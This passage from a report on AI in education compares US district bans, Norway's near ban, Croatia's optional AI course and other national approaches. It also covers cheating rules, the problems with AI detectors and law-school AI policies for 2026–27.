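| March | Boulder Valley, Colorado | Blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices |
| 15 April | Palm Beach County, Florida | Allowed student AI use, with limits set by teachers |
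| 21 April and 23 June | Los Angeles | Ordered a screen-time policy, then set limits for every grade |
| 16 July | Fairfax County, Virginia | Barred generative AI in elementary schools; no tablets or laptops in preschool and kindergarten |
| 2 September | New York City | Announced an AI moratorium through eighth grade and new screen rules |
| 2 September | Los Angeles | Disclosed an AI block for all grades |
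| 7 October | Frederick County, Maryland | Banned student AI use from pre-kindergarten to 12th grade |
| By 11 November | Chicago | Blocked generative AI for students |

The two cities joined an existing trend of limiting student AI use. Fairfax County had barred younger children from using generative AI before either announcement, and Chicago candidates had been signing their pledge since 3 August. New York and Los Angeles went further by including middle school students and, in Los Angeles, high school students, and their limits affected far more children. Los Angeles has a better claim to having led on screen time, because Klein describes it as among the first districts to set maximums by grade.

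Two more bans in three months is few for a country with about 13,000 school districts, though national reporters may have missed some in smaller places. Either ban is also hard to link to the limits in New York City and Los Angeles. Frederick County's ban followed the district's own Gemini rollout, while state law required Maryland boards to have a policy. Chicago's ban followed a local campaign that began before September, and it became public about a week after Google announced its new terms for search.

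Campaigners link districts more directly. Schools Beyond Screens now has members campaigning for limits in Chicago and Baltimore, so a demand that succeeds in Los Angeles can quickly reach other school boards. But districts can also make similar decisions independently. Chicago's district was already looking for a way to suppress Google's AI summaries on 11 November, a few days before the change in Los Angeles became public.

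## How do Norway and Croatia handle AI in schools?

In June 2026, about two and a half months before New York and Los Angeles announced their limits, Norway's government advised schools to keep AI away from most children up to seventh grade. Croatia offers an optional course from fifth grade in which children learn how AI works and use chatbots with a teacher's help.

Both governments want students to understand AI. They disagree about whether an 11-year-old should use it in order to do so.

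### Norway's near ban

Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre announced the policy on 19 June. His government told the Directorate for Education and Training (Udir) to send schools national recommendations with three levels, according to Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen*. In grades 1 to 7, schools should generally give students no access to AI. In grades 8 to 10, students may use it gradually and cautiously, but only after their teachers have learned enough about it. Upper secondary students should learn to use it well, to prepare for further study and work.

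The recommendations were due to apply from the start of the school year in late August. The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools* gives the ages of students in the first seven grades as 6 to 13. The word "bans" in its headline overstates the policy, because the government issued advice rather than a law. A municipality could disregard that advice and let its sixth-graders use a chatbot without breaking a ban.

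Norway's education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, said students who need AI-based tools would still get them. She also asked the directorate to look at language teaching and individually adapted lessons, where she thought good AI could help. New York's exceptions for disabled children and English learners cover much the same students.

Støre argued that uncritical use of AI makes students more likely to skip important steps in learning, when results were already falling. One in four Norwegian students reads below the level the OECD considers necessary for further education and work. Nordtun added that the youngest students lack the knowledge, critical reflection and self-regulation to use AI well, in a press release quoted in *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen* (Elster, 2026). Støre cited research for his claim about skipped steps, but for the youngest children, Norway's argument, like New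 York's, depends on reasoning about child development.

Many primary schools will have to change what they do. In a national survey from autumn 2025, 65 per cent of primary school leaders and 89 per cent of lower secondary school leaders said their students used AI. These figures do not show how many children in each school used it, or how often.

Critics disagreed about whether the government had done too much or too little. The leader of Norway's largest teachers' union welcomed clearer national guidelines but called removing access for every primary student "very intrusive". Ola Svenneby, a Conservative politician, found the announcement "surprisingly passive". In May, Parliament had already unanimously backed his party's proposal that the government provide clear guidelines for each age.

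### From tablets back to books

Norway adopted classroom technology early. Its schools got their first classroom computers in the 1990s and tablets after the iPad appeared in 2010, according to Ammon News' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026), which reprints a Reuters story. The government banned smartphones from schools in 2024. Støre now partly blames phones, screens and algorithms for a decline in results since about 2015. Nordtun said in June that Norway must not repeat the mistake of "uncritically" giving digital devices to the youngest students.

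The directorate's earlier advice on AI was much looser. In June 2024, it let school owners, mostly municipalities, decide whether to offer students AI (Udir, 2024). It asked them to fit any use to students' age and maturity, and to take particular care with the youngest. Two years later the government replaced these local decisions with a national recommendation, much as New York replaced its traffic-light draft with limits by grade.

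Since 1 August 2026, Norway's national curriculum has required particular care with digital devices in grades 1 to 4, where they must not dominate teaching, as Udir informed municipalities and schools. Schools have to follow the curriculum, so this rule is more binding than the advice on AI. It sets no limit in minutes, so teachers don't have to count them as they do in Los Angeles, but they do have to decide what "dominate" means.

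On the day he announced the AI policy, Støre proposed a law guaranteeing printed teaching materials in primary and lower secondary schools. Experiments give the proposal some support, since readers tend to understand informational texts better on paper.

Norway's government later included AI-free primary schools in a wider plan, along with more reading, writing and arithmetic in the first two grades, more physical activity and more practical learning. Digi.no's *Regjeringen innrømmer negativ trend for skolen* reports that the plan came after the national auditor found that nearly one in three students leave compulsory school with poor reading and arithmetic skills. If those skills improve, it will be hard to tell how much the AI policy contributed.

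### Croatia's optional course

The Croatian Academic and Research Network (CARNET), a public body that provides digital services to schools, runs a project called BrAIn with European Union funding. Croatia told other member states in the Council of the European Union's *Navigating the AI Era* (2026) that the project's total value is €16 million up to 2029. The project's main product is a course called "Artificial Intelligence: From Concept to Application".

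The course takes 35 hours a year, about an hour a week. Students in grades 5 to 8, mostly aged 11 to 14, take it as an extracurricular activity, and secondary students take it as an elective. CARNET published the part for the last two years of secondary school by the start of September 2026, so students can now take the course from fifth grade until they leave school, according to Bug.hr's *Kurikuli o umjetnoj inteligenciji dostupni od 5. razreda osnovne*.

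The course is optional for both students and teachers. In *Extended editions of the curriculum “Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), CARNET calls the curricula "neither an obligation nor a limitation" and invites teachers to choose the parts that suit their students. When schools asked, CARNET (2025) said they did not need a minimum number of participants.

In May 2026 Croatia reported that 240 schools, nearly 5,200 students and more than 400 teachers had taken part in the course. That is about 22 students per school, so most students at participating schools probably did not take it. In September Bug.hr gave a lower count of 205 schools, 121 primary and 84 secondary. The higher figure may include schools that had signed up but not yet taught the course.

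Nine people wrote the grade 5 and 6 version of CARNET's *Umjetna inteligencija* (2025), and six of them worked in schools. The others included an editor at a textbook publisher and the director of a software company. A Catholic university, the state agency for vocational education and an AI association advised them.

### What an 11-year-old does on the course

Fifth-graders start with ideas such as data and algorithms, and look for AI in familiar things like robot vacuum cleaners and video recommendations. Some activities, such as playing memory games with cards or acting out how an algorithm works, need no AI.

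They then use generative AI with the teacher's help. They learn to recognise a good prompt (the instruction a user gives a chatbot) and enter prepared prompts to produce a text or picture. They may also use AI to help make a comic or a quiz. Afterwards they compare the AI's output with other sources and suggest corrections. For example, the class could check each fact in a chatbot's paragraph about the Adriatic Sea against a textbook and rewrite the sentences that were wrong.

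The other half of the course is about responsible use. Students learn to protect personal information, recognise deepfakes and check AI's answers before sharing them.

CARNET also lists tools that teachers might use. With some, children train a simple program to recognise images or sounds and see how poor examples lead to poor results. Others are closer to the software that worries American parents, including Perplexity, which answers questions in finished prose, and Photomath, which New York State Senator Jabari Brisport remembers students using to avoid writing out their own maths. Whether a student learns from Photomath's mistakes or copies its solutions depends largely on the teacher. CARNET later published a separate overview of AI tools and stressed that it did not officially endorse them.

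Teachers of any subject may run the course. At Vidici primary school, an art teacher is among those who lead it, according to the school's *Umjetna inteligencija* (2026). CARNET offers teachers workshops, webinars, online courses and a peer-training scheme.

Croatia piloted the course in 2024–25, before it had national rules on AI in class. CARNET announced the first guidelines on 22 April 2026 (*Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Education Published*, 2026), though Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, dates them to February. Under the guidelines, teachers should use AI only where it clearly adds educational value and must keep control of final grades.

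### Does the Croatian course work?

The most detailed published results come from vocational schools, where 68 teachers and 1,018 students took part in the pilot. Cedefop reported in October 2025 that three-quarters of the teachers saw high or exceptional student interest, and that more than 90 per cent said they would continue. The teachers also wanted more training and examples of good lessons. In a separate survey of 135 vocational students, most considered the subject valuable, though some couldn't see what it had to do with their future trade.

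These answers show that the people who chose the course mostly liked it, but not whether students became better at spotting a false answer or used AI more sensibly for homework. To find out, CARNET could give students the same chatbot text with planted errors before and after the course, and give it to similar students who had not taken the course.

In the course's pilot year, 28 teachers took part in action research, in which teachers study their own lessons and change them as they go. CARNET used their experience to revise the course's content and goals.

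The course reaches few of the students who already use AI. In a 2025 survey of 3,913 primary and secondary students for the same project, about 40 to 50 per cent of the secondary students reported using AI every day for learning and homework.

Croatia is also preparing to give students its own chatbot, a "virtual learning assistant" that was in final testing in May. It is meant to help students in Croatian, by text or voice, and only if their parents agree. Croatia says the assistant will work without sharing students' grades, which Los Angeles's failed chatbot, Ed, drew on. A small national data centre is due to store and process the data, which could make schools less dependent on a company like Google but would also make the state responsible for maintaining and updating the system.

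### Keeping AI from children while teaching them about it

Denmark most explicitly combines limits on AI use with lessons about AI. The national guidelines that the government announced on 25 November 2026 advise against students using generative AI before seventh grade but recommend teaching them about it from fourth to sixth grade. From seventh grade, students should use it only where it helps them learn the subject. B.T.'s *Minister* (2026) states that these are guidelines, not a general ban. A fifth-grader might therefore discuss why a chatbot invents facts, using an example the teacher has printed, two years before using a chatbot in class.

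Nordtun said children in Norway must still learn about AI, but the June announcement did not include a course for primary schools. In New York, only high schools teach students about AI without letting them use it in class, and this applies to students outside the pilots and career courses. Croatia teaches children about AI partly by having them use it.

| | Norway | Croatia | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
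| When students may start to use AI in class | Cautiously from 8th grade | From 5th grade in the optional course | High school, in career courses and pilots only |
| Teaching about AI | Ministers want it, but announced no primary course in June | Optional, 35 hours a year from 5th grade | Two 45-minute modules a year in high school; none planned for younger grades |
| Who decides | The government recommends; school owners carry it out | CARNET writes the course; schools and teachers choose whether to use it | The district, for all its schools |
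| How long it lasts | No end date; the directorate will keep reviewing it | The project runs until 2029 | One school year, unless the city extends it |

New York City principals must follow the local moratorium, while Norway's national government can only press municipalities to follow its advice. But Norway's advice has no expiry date, so schools there can plan for it beyond next summer.

Estonia has taken a third approach by giving older students AI nationwide. Its AI Leap programme, a partnership between the state and private companies announced in February 2025, planned to start that September with about 20,000 students in 10th and 11th grade and to train their teachers. OpenAI agreed to supply a version of ChatGPT made for education. The programme was meant to make AI part of ordinary upper secondary schooling, whereas New York limits its pilots to five classes per school. Reaching whole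 year groups at once is fairer to students than a small pilot, but it leaves researchers with few similar students outside the programme for comparison.

### What a US district can learn from them

New York's school district has more students than all of Norway's primary and lower secondary schools together, so size alone is no reason to dismiss these examples. The bigger problem is that none of them yet provides good evidence about learning. *Kunstig intelligens i skolen* (Marti, Rønning and Johansen, 2026), a report for the directorate, examines Norwegian school leaders' experiences with AI, but it came out in June, before the new recommendations applied.

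International tests will not soon show how well either country's approach works. The next PISA round is due in 2029, and most of the Norwegian students who take it will have started eighth grade in August 2026, having left primary school before the near ban began. Croatia's volunteers are hard to compare with other students because children who sign up for an extra hour about AI are probably already more interested in technology.

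Norway can add a rule about devices to every subject's curriculum nationwide, but a US district can do so only for its own schools. Croatia can build a chatbot for the whole country, while Los Angeles depended on a small start-up for its chatbot, Ed. A US district would also have to check the tools Croatia recommends against American privacy law.

Adopting another country's rules and teaching materials is easier than reproducing its results. Los Angeles could adopt Norway's condition that teachers learn about AI before their students get access, whatever age limit its board chooses. New York could use parts of the Croatian course for grades 5 and 6, which CARNET lets others translate and adapt for non-commercial purposes. The card games and the lessons on deepfakes and privacy don't require children to use a chatbot, so teachers could start them during the moratorium.

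## How have the rules on cheating changed, from schools to law programmes?

Most US schools let teachers decide whether students may use AI on an assignment and whether a student has cheated. Many universities also let instructors set the rules, but increasingly ask students to declare their use of AI or explain their work aloud. Law schools have written some of the most detailed new rules. Several revised theirs for 2026–27 before New York and Los Angeles announced their limits in September.

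### Why blocking AI at school does not protect homework

A chatbot can now complete most ordinary homework. The AI in Google's search engine finished all 180 assignments in one safety test, and students can use it on a phone at home. "Anything you send home, you have to assume is being AI'ed," Casey Cuny, an English teacher of 23 years, said in Fortune (2025). *Teachers worried about students cheating with AI* (DeJager, 2026) cites a College Board survey in which 84 per cent of high school students said they had used generative AI for schoolwork in 2025. Other national surveys found lower figures, perhaps partly because some included younger teenagers.

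AI agents are a further problem for online courses. These tools take actions or complete tasks with several steps for the user, sometimes without a new instruction at each step. With a student's login, an agent can open the course page, go through the readings, take the quiz and post a comment in the class discussion. A filter on a school laptop cannot stop a student from using an agent on the family computer. The University of Chicago Law School's *Law School Policy on Generative AI* (2023), which the school revised this autumn, now covers "agentic" tools.

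Students can also cheat on work done in school. At King Drew Medical Magnet High School in Los Angeles, some students who had poor marks all semester suddenly got A grades on a test. Teachers found that they had scanned the questions with Google Lens, an image search tool built into Chrome, which showed them answers and explanations, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Cheating Hits LA Schools as Educators Scramble to Respond*.

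DeJager, who studies AI in schools and surveyed 303 school staff in Wisconsin, argues in Fortune (2026) that catching cheats is only part of the problem. Teachers also need evidence that students have learned, and a finished worksheet no longer provides much.

### Homework rules in New York and Los Angeles

New York has not set a general rule on AI in homework. In March, New York City Public Schools released draft guidance that it said included policies on academic integrity. But Remapping Debate's *NYC DOE* (2026) found "homework and academic integrity" among the topics still "under development", with guidance promised in about three months. The September policy's only mention of homework is a rule that students in the Edia maths pilot may not use the program for it.

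Some schools had already written their own rules. Williamsburg Charter High School in Brooklyn banned ChatGPT on school devices during the 2025–26 school year, according to a student, Jeremiah Dickerson. He told Route Fifty (2026) that some students misused AI, but he doubted that a ban would prepare him for a college where AI was everywhere.

The September policy does not say who should judge a suspected case of AI cheating. New York City Public Schools' *Discipline Code*, which has one version for kindergarten to fifth grade and another for grades 6 to 12, sets general standards of behaviour and explains how families can appeal against decisions. Schools would presumably apply it to AI cheating. The district adopted this year's code after a hearing on 22 June, more than two months before it announced the moratorium.

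The September policy forbids staff from using AI for grading or for decisions about students, which could matter in such a case. An AI detector is an AI tool, so a teacher who failed an essay only because of a detector's score would arguably break this rule.

The Los Angeles Unified School District (2023) has students sign computer rules that tell older students to cite AI and require everyone to be honest in all digital communications. But LAist reported that the district has no policy against using AI for schoolwork on a personal device. A tenth-grader who drafts an essay with ChatGPT on her phone may therefore break her teacher's rules without breaking any district rule on AI.

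Under *ELD and Introduction to Art Classroom AI Policy*, written by one California teacher of English learners and art students, a student whom the teacher suspects of using AI against instructions first gets a chance to show otherwise. The same teacher then makes the first judgement and may refer the student to the principal for academic dishonesty.

In late July, the school board in Manassas, Virginia, refused to add rules on student AI use to its code of conduct. Board member Sara Brescia had proposed that students could use AI only with a teacher's permission and would have to cite it, with penalties up to expulsion. Another member, Lisa Stevens, objected that this would burden teachers without giving them a way to identify AI-written work, according to Chalkbeat (2026).

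### Bans, permission and disclosure

Students in an introductory biochemistry course at Harvard Extension School, which teaches mostly online, may not use AI on any graded assignment. A total ban is the easiest rule to explain, but it is hard to enforce online because an instructor cannot see what else is on a student's screen. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Extension School Instructors Navigate AI in the Classroom Amid Decentralized Policies* (2026) reported in November that some other instructors at the school were gradually allowing AI again, the opposite of what New York and Los Angeles had done two months earlier.

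Other institutions let teachers set the rules on AI use for each assignment. Palm Beach County's school board adopted this approach in April, and the California Department of Education's *Model Policy* recommends it to the state's districts. The drawback is that a student with six teachers may have six sets of rules, some of which can change between assignments. The *Model Policy* therefore asks teachers to explain each rule and the reason for it to students and families.

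Under a disclosure rule, students must say when they have used AI. California's model policy treats AI-generated work submitted without clear disclosure as plagiarism. It also calls for teachers to disclose their own use, which might answer students who wonder why teachers can use chatbots and they cannot. Los Angeles does not have to follow the policy, which the state wrote under a 2024 law and last reviewed in June 2026.

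Disclosure rules depend on students' honesty. A student who admits that AI suggested her essay's structure may face questions, while a classmate who had AI write his whole essay can stay silent. The rules work best when students have little to fear from telling the truth.

UK universities also increasingly rely on declarations, students' own admissions and vivas (oral examinations) in misconduct cases, according to *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), which covers the procedures of all 140 universities. The report, by the higher education publication Wonkhe, also found fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. Safeguards matter because a nervous student may do badly in a viva about an essay she wrote herself.

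### Work on paper, and questions aloud

Many teachers have moved graded work into the classroom. Jennifer Kim, a Los Angeles teacher, told The Korea Daily that she now gives quizzes on paper whenever possible. Schools can also use a locked browser, which stops students from opening other sites or programs on a laptop during a test. Students can still photograph questions with a phone, so someone has to watch the room.

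The Los Angeles screen limits are another reason to give essay tests on paper. The limits exempt tests required by the district or state, but apparently not a teacher's own essay tests. From January, a 60-minute typed essay would use up an eighth-grader's weekly screen time for English.

If teachers grade only the work they can supervise in class, students will get less practice at long projects. A student can write a short argument in a 45-minute class, but she can't spend two weeks reading about the Dust Bowl, change her mind and rewrite the introduction.

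Some instructors instead ask students for evidence of how they wrote their work. Rachael Zeleny, who directs the writing programme at the University of Baltimore, saw a surge in suspicious essays last year. She recommended Brisk, a free app that tracks students' activity as they write, according to *These teachers fight AI cheating* (Tiku, 2026). The record would show whether a student pasted in five paragraphs at once. It is less useful against someone who slowly retypes a chatbot's essay from a phone, and it means monitoring honest students.

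Teachers can use oral questions to check whether students understand their own work. Christopher Harris, who runs a school library system in western New York, suggested to Chalkbeat that students could submit oral assignments or explain how they had responded to feedback on a project. At ten minutes per student, a class of 30 would take 300 minutes, or nearly seven 45-minute lessons, so few high school teachers could do this for every essay.

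### Why AI detectors are disputed

An AI detector estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. Many detectors measure how predictable the wording is, because language models tend to produce likely words. The teacher has only this estimate, with no copied source to compare with the essay as proof.

Even a low error rate can cause many false accusations. Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays, 200 of them written by AI, and a detector catches 80 per cent of those but also flags 2 per cent of the honest ones. It would correctly flag 160 essays and wrongly flag 16, so about one accused student in 11 would be innocent. If AI wrote only 20 of the essays, the same detector would flag 16 of them and about 20 honest ones, so most of the accused students would be innocent. These rates are hypothetical, and a real detector's rates vary with the kind of writing and the AI model.

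Students writing in a second language may face a higher risk of being falsely accused of using AI. They often use common words and simple sentences, and a detector can misclassify this predictable style as AI-generated. TeachAI, which publishes guidance for schools, lists false reports that non-native English speakers have plagiarized among the risks of biased AI. A detector with a low average error rate could therefore be a poor choice for a class of newly arrived students who are still learning English.

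Detectors also miss essays that students have disguised. Paige Wyatt, a former high school English teacher, told Chalkbeat that her students used tools such as QuillBot to make AI writing sound more like their own. She had spent her own money on detectors because her school did not help her catch cheats. She left teaching last year, partly because of AI.

Chalkbeat found in a review published on 2 September that half of the ten largest US districts explicitly discourage AI detectors. More than a third of states urge schools not to rely on detectors alone, and cite studies showing that they work badly and flag students' genuine writing. California's model policy says a detector should not be the sole basis for a lower grade or a punishment. It tells schools to look at the student's engagement, use another form of assessment and gather evidence of who wrote the work. It also tells them to explain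 to families how a student can rebut an accusation.

Discouraging detectors does not give teachers another way to deal with cheating. Chalkbeat found that 37 states and the District of Columbia had published advice on AI in schools, but that the advice often devoted only a page or a few paragraphs to academic integrity. New York State had published none. Justin Reich, an education technology researcher at MIT, said there was no evidence-based policy for stopping AI cheating and that "we're just making stuff up".

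### What law schools changed for 2026–27

Law schools disagree widely about AI. Since the summer, the University of California, Berkeley's law school has banned students from using it even to outline or edit work submitted for credit, according to Bloomberg Government's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss*. The University of Wisconsin Law School's *Use of Generative AI* (2025) also prohibits AI in academic work by default, but lets instructors make exceptions and require students to keep a record of their use.

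Columbia Law School in New York relaxed its rules on using AI for papers. Its 2025 policy banned students from using AI to help draft any part of a graded paper, even if they documented it. Under the policy that replaced it on 1 August 2026, students may use AI for research, criticism of their arguments and help with phrasing. The school still requires that submitted work be "student-composed, not AI-generated", and says that editing or paraphrasing a chatbot's text is not enough to make it the student's own. Students must disclose "any use of AI that contributes to a written submission".

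Columbia's main test is whether students can explain and defend what they hand in. This is harder to get around than a disclosure form, but a good student could still read an AI-written argument closely enough to defend it without having thought of any of it. It will also be hard to tell an AI's "alternate phrasing", which Columbia allows, from AI-generated writing, which it forbids, once a student has accepted 50 suggestions.

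By default, the University of Chicago Law School bars students from using AI for anything that would count as plagiarism if a person had done the same work without credit. A student may ask a chatbot for paper topics, as she might ask a professor, but may not have it write a paragraph, even if she discloses this in a footnote.

The table compares the two schools' default rules. Instructors at both can usually set different rules if they put them in the syllabus.

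| | Columbia | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | No AI without the instructor's written permission, even for translation | No AI unless the instructor says otherwise |
| Ideas and research | Students may use AI but must check its sources | Students may use AI to brainstorm; ordinary search tools do not count as AI, but AI-written summaries do |
| Editing | AI may correct errors and suggest wording; students must judge each suggestion | AI may proofread; a tool that rewrites whole sentences counts as generative AI |
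| Disclosure | Students must disclose AI use that contributes to their work | No general duty to disclose; disclosure does not excuse a forbidden use |
| In class | No AI without permission | No laptops, tablets or phones in core first-year courses, with some exceptions |

In a strategy adopted on 9 July, the University of Chicago Law School moved all exams in core first-year courses into the classroom for 2026–27, with no access to the internet, electronic files or apps. Students must also discuss their main research paper in person with the supervising professor, starting with those entering their second year. The school considered having students write under supervision instead, but did not want to lose the "sustained and independent effort" of working on a paper for weeks.

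Suspected cheating cases at Columbia go to an associate dean, who checks whether the accusation has a reasonable basis. The associate dean can then propose an informal resolution or, after consulting a vice dean, refer the case to the university's Center for Student Success and Intervention. In high schools, the teacher who suspects a student is usually also the first person to investigate.

Neither law school presents its policy as a response to the school districts. Chicago formed an AI committee in early 2023, and Columbia set up its AI task force in autumn 2025. Both published their main changes before 2 September, so the New York and Los Angeles announcements cannot have caused them.

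### Why law is a special case

Legal employers rely heavily on grades, and Chicago says its grading is meant to give them useful information about students. If a chatbot wrote much of a student's work, a law firm could learn little from her A in contracts about how well she could read a contract.

Lawyers also owe courts a duty of candour, which forbids knowingly making false statements of fact or law to a judge. A chatbot can invent a court case that looks real, and a lawyer who cites it without checking can mislead the court and harm a client. Columbia therefore tells students to verify every source that AI finds and to read legal authorities carefully before citing them. Chicago's law clinics, where students work for real clients, are writing their own rules to keep AI errors out of court filings.

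At Columbia, students in clinics may use AI for client work unless their instructor forbids it, but they may not enter confidential information without express permission. The school tells them to treat everything about a client as confidential unless a supervisor says otherwise.

But Chicago expects many law students, possibly most, to spend the summer after their first year working for employers who want them to use AI for research and writing. Law schools therefore have a stronger reason to teach AI than middle schools, whose students will not start such jobs for many years.

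Chicago has therefore built AI into its first-year legal research and writing course. Students learn to write without it, but also use it for research, revision and preparing for oral argument. They then review their writing and their use of AI with an instructor. The school wants them to be able to find and fix the weaknesses in an AI's work by the end of the year. Columbia has added AI training to its orientation for new students and is introducing AI lessons in selected first-year courses.

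The University of Texas School of Law plans to include AI learning goals in required courses, including professional responsibility (legal ethics) and legal research and writing. Bloomberg Government reported that it also planned to give all students, faculty and staff licences for leading AI models this autumn. Yet in a June memo the dean, Robert Chesney, told professors to rely more on questioning students aloud. According to Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026), he called class time "the sole context in which a professor can be certain" that a student is learning without AI.
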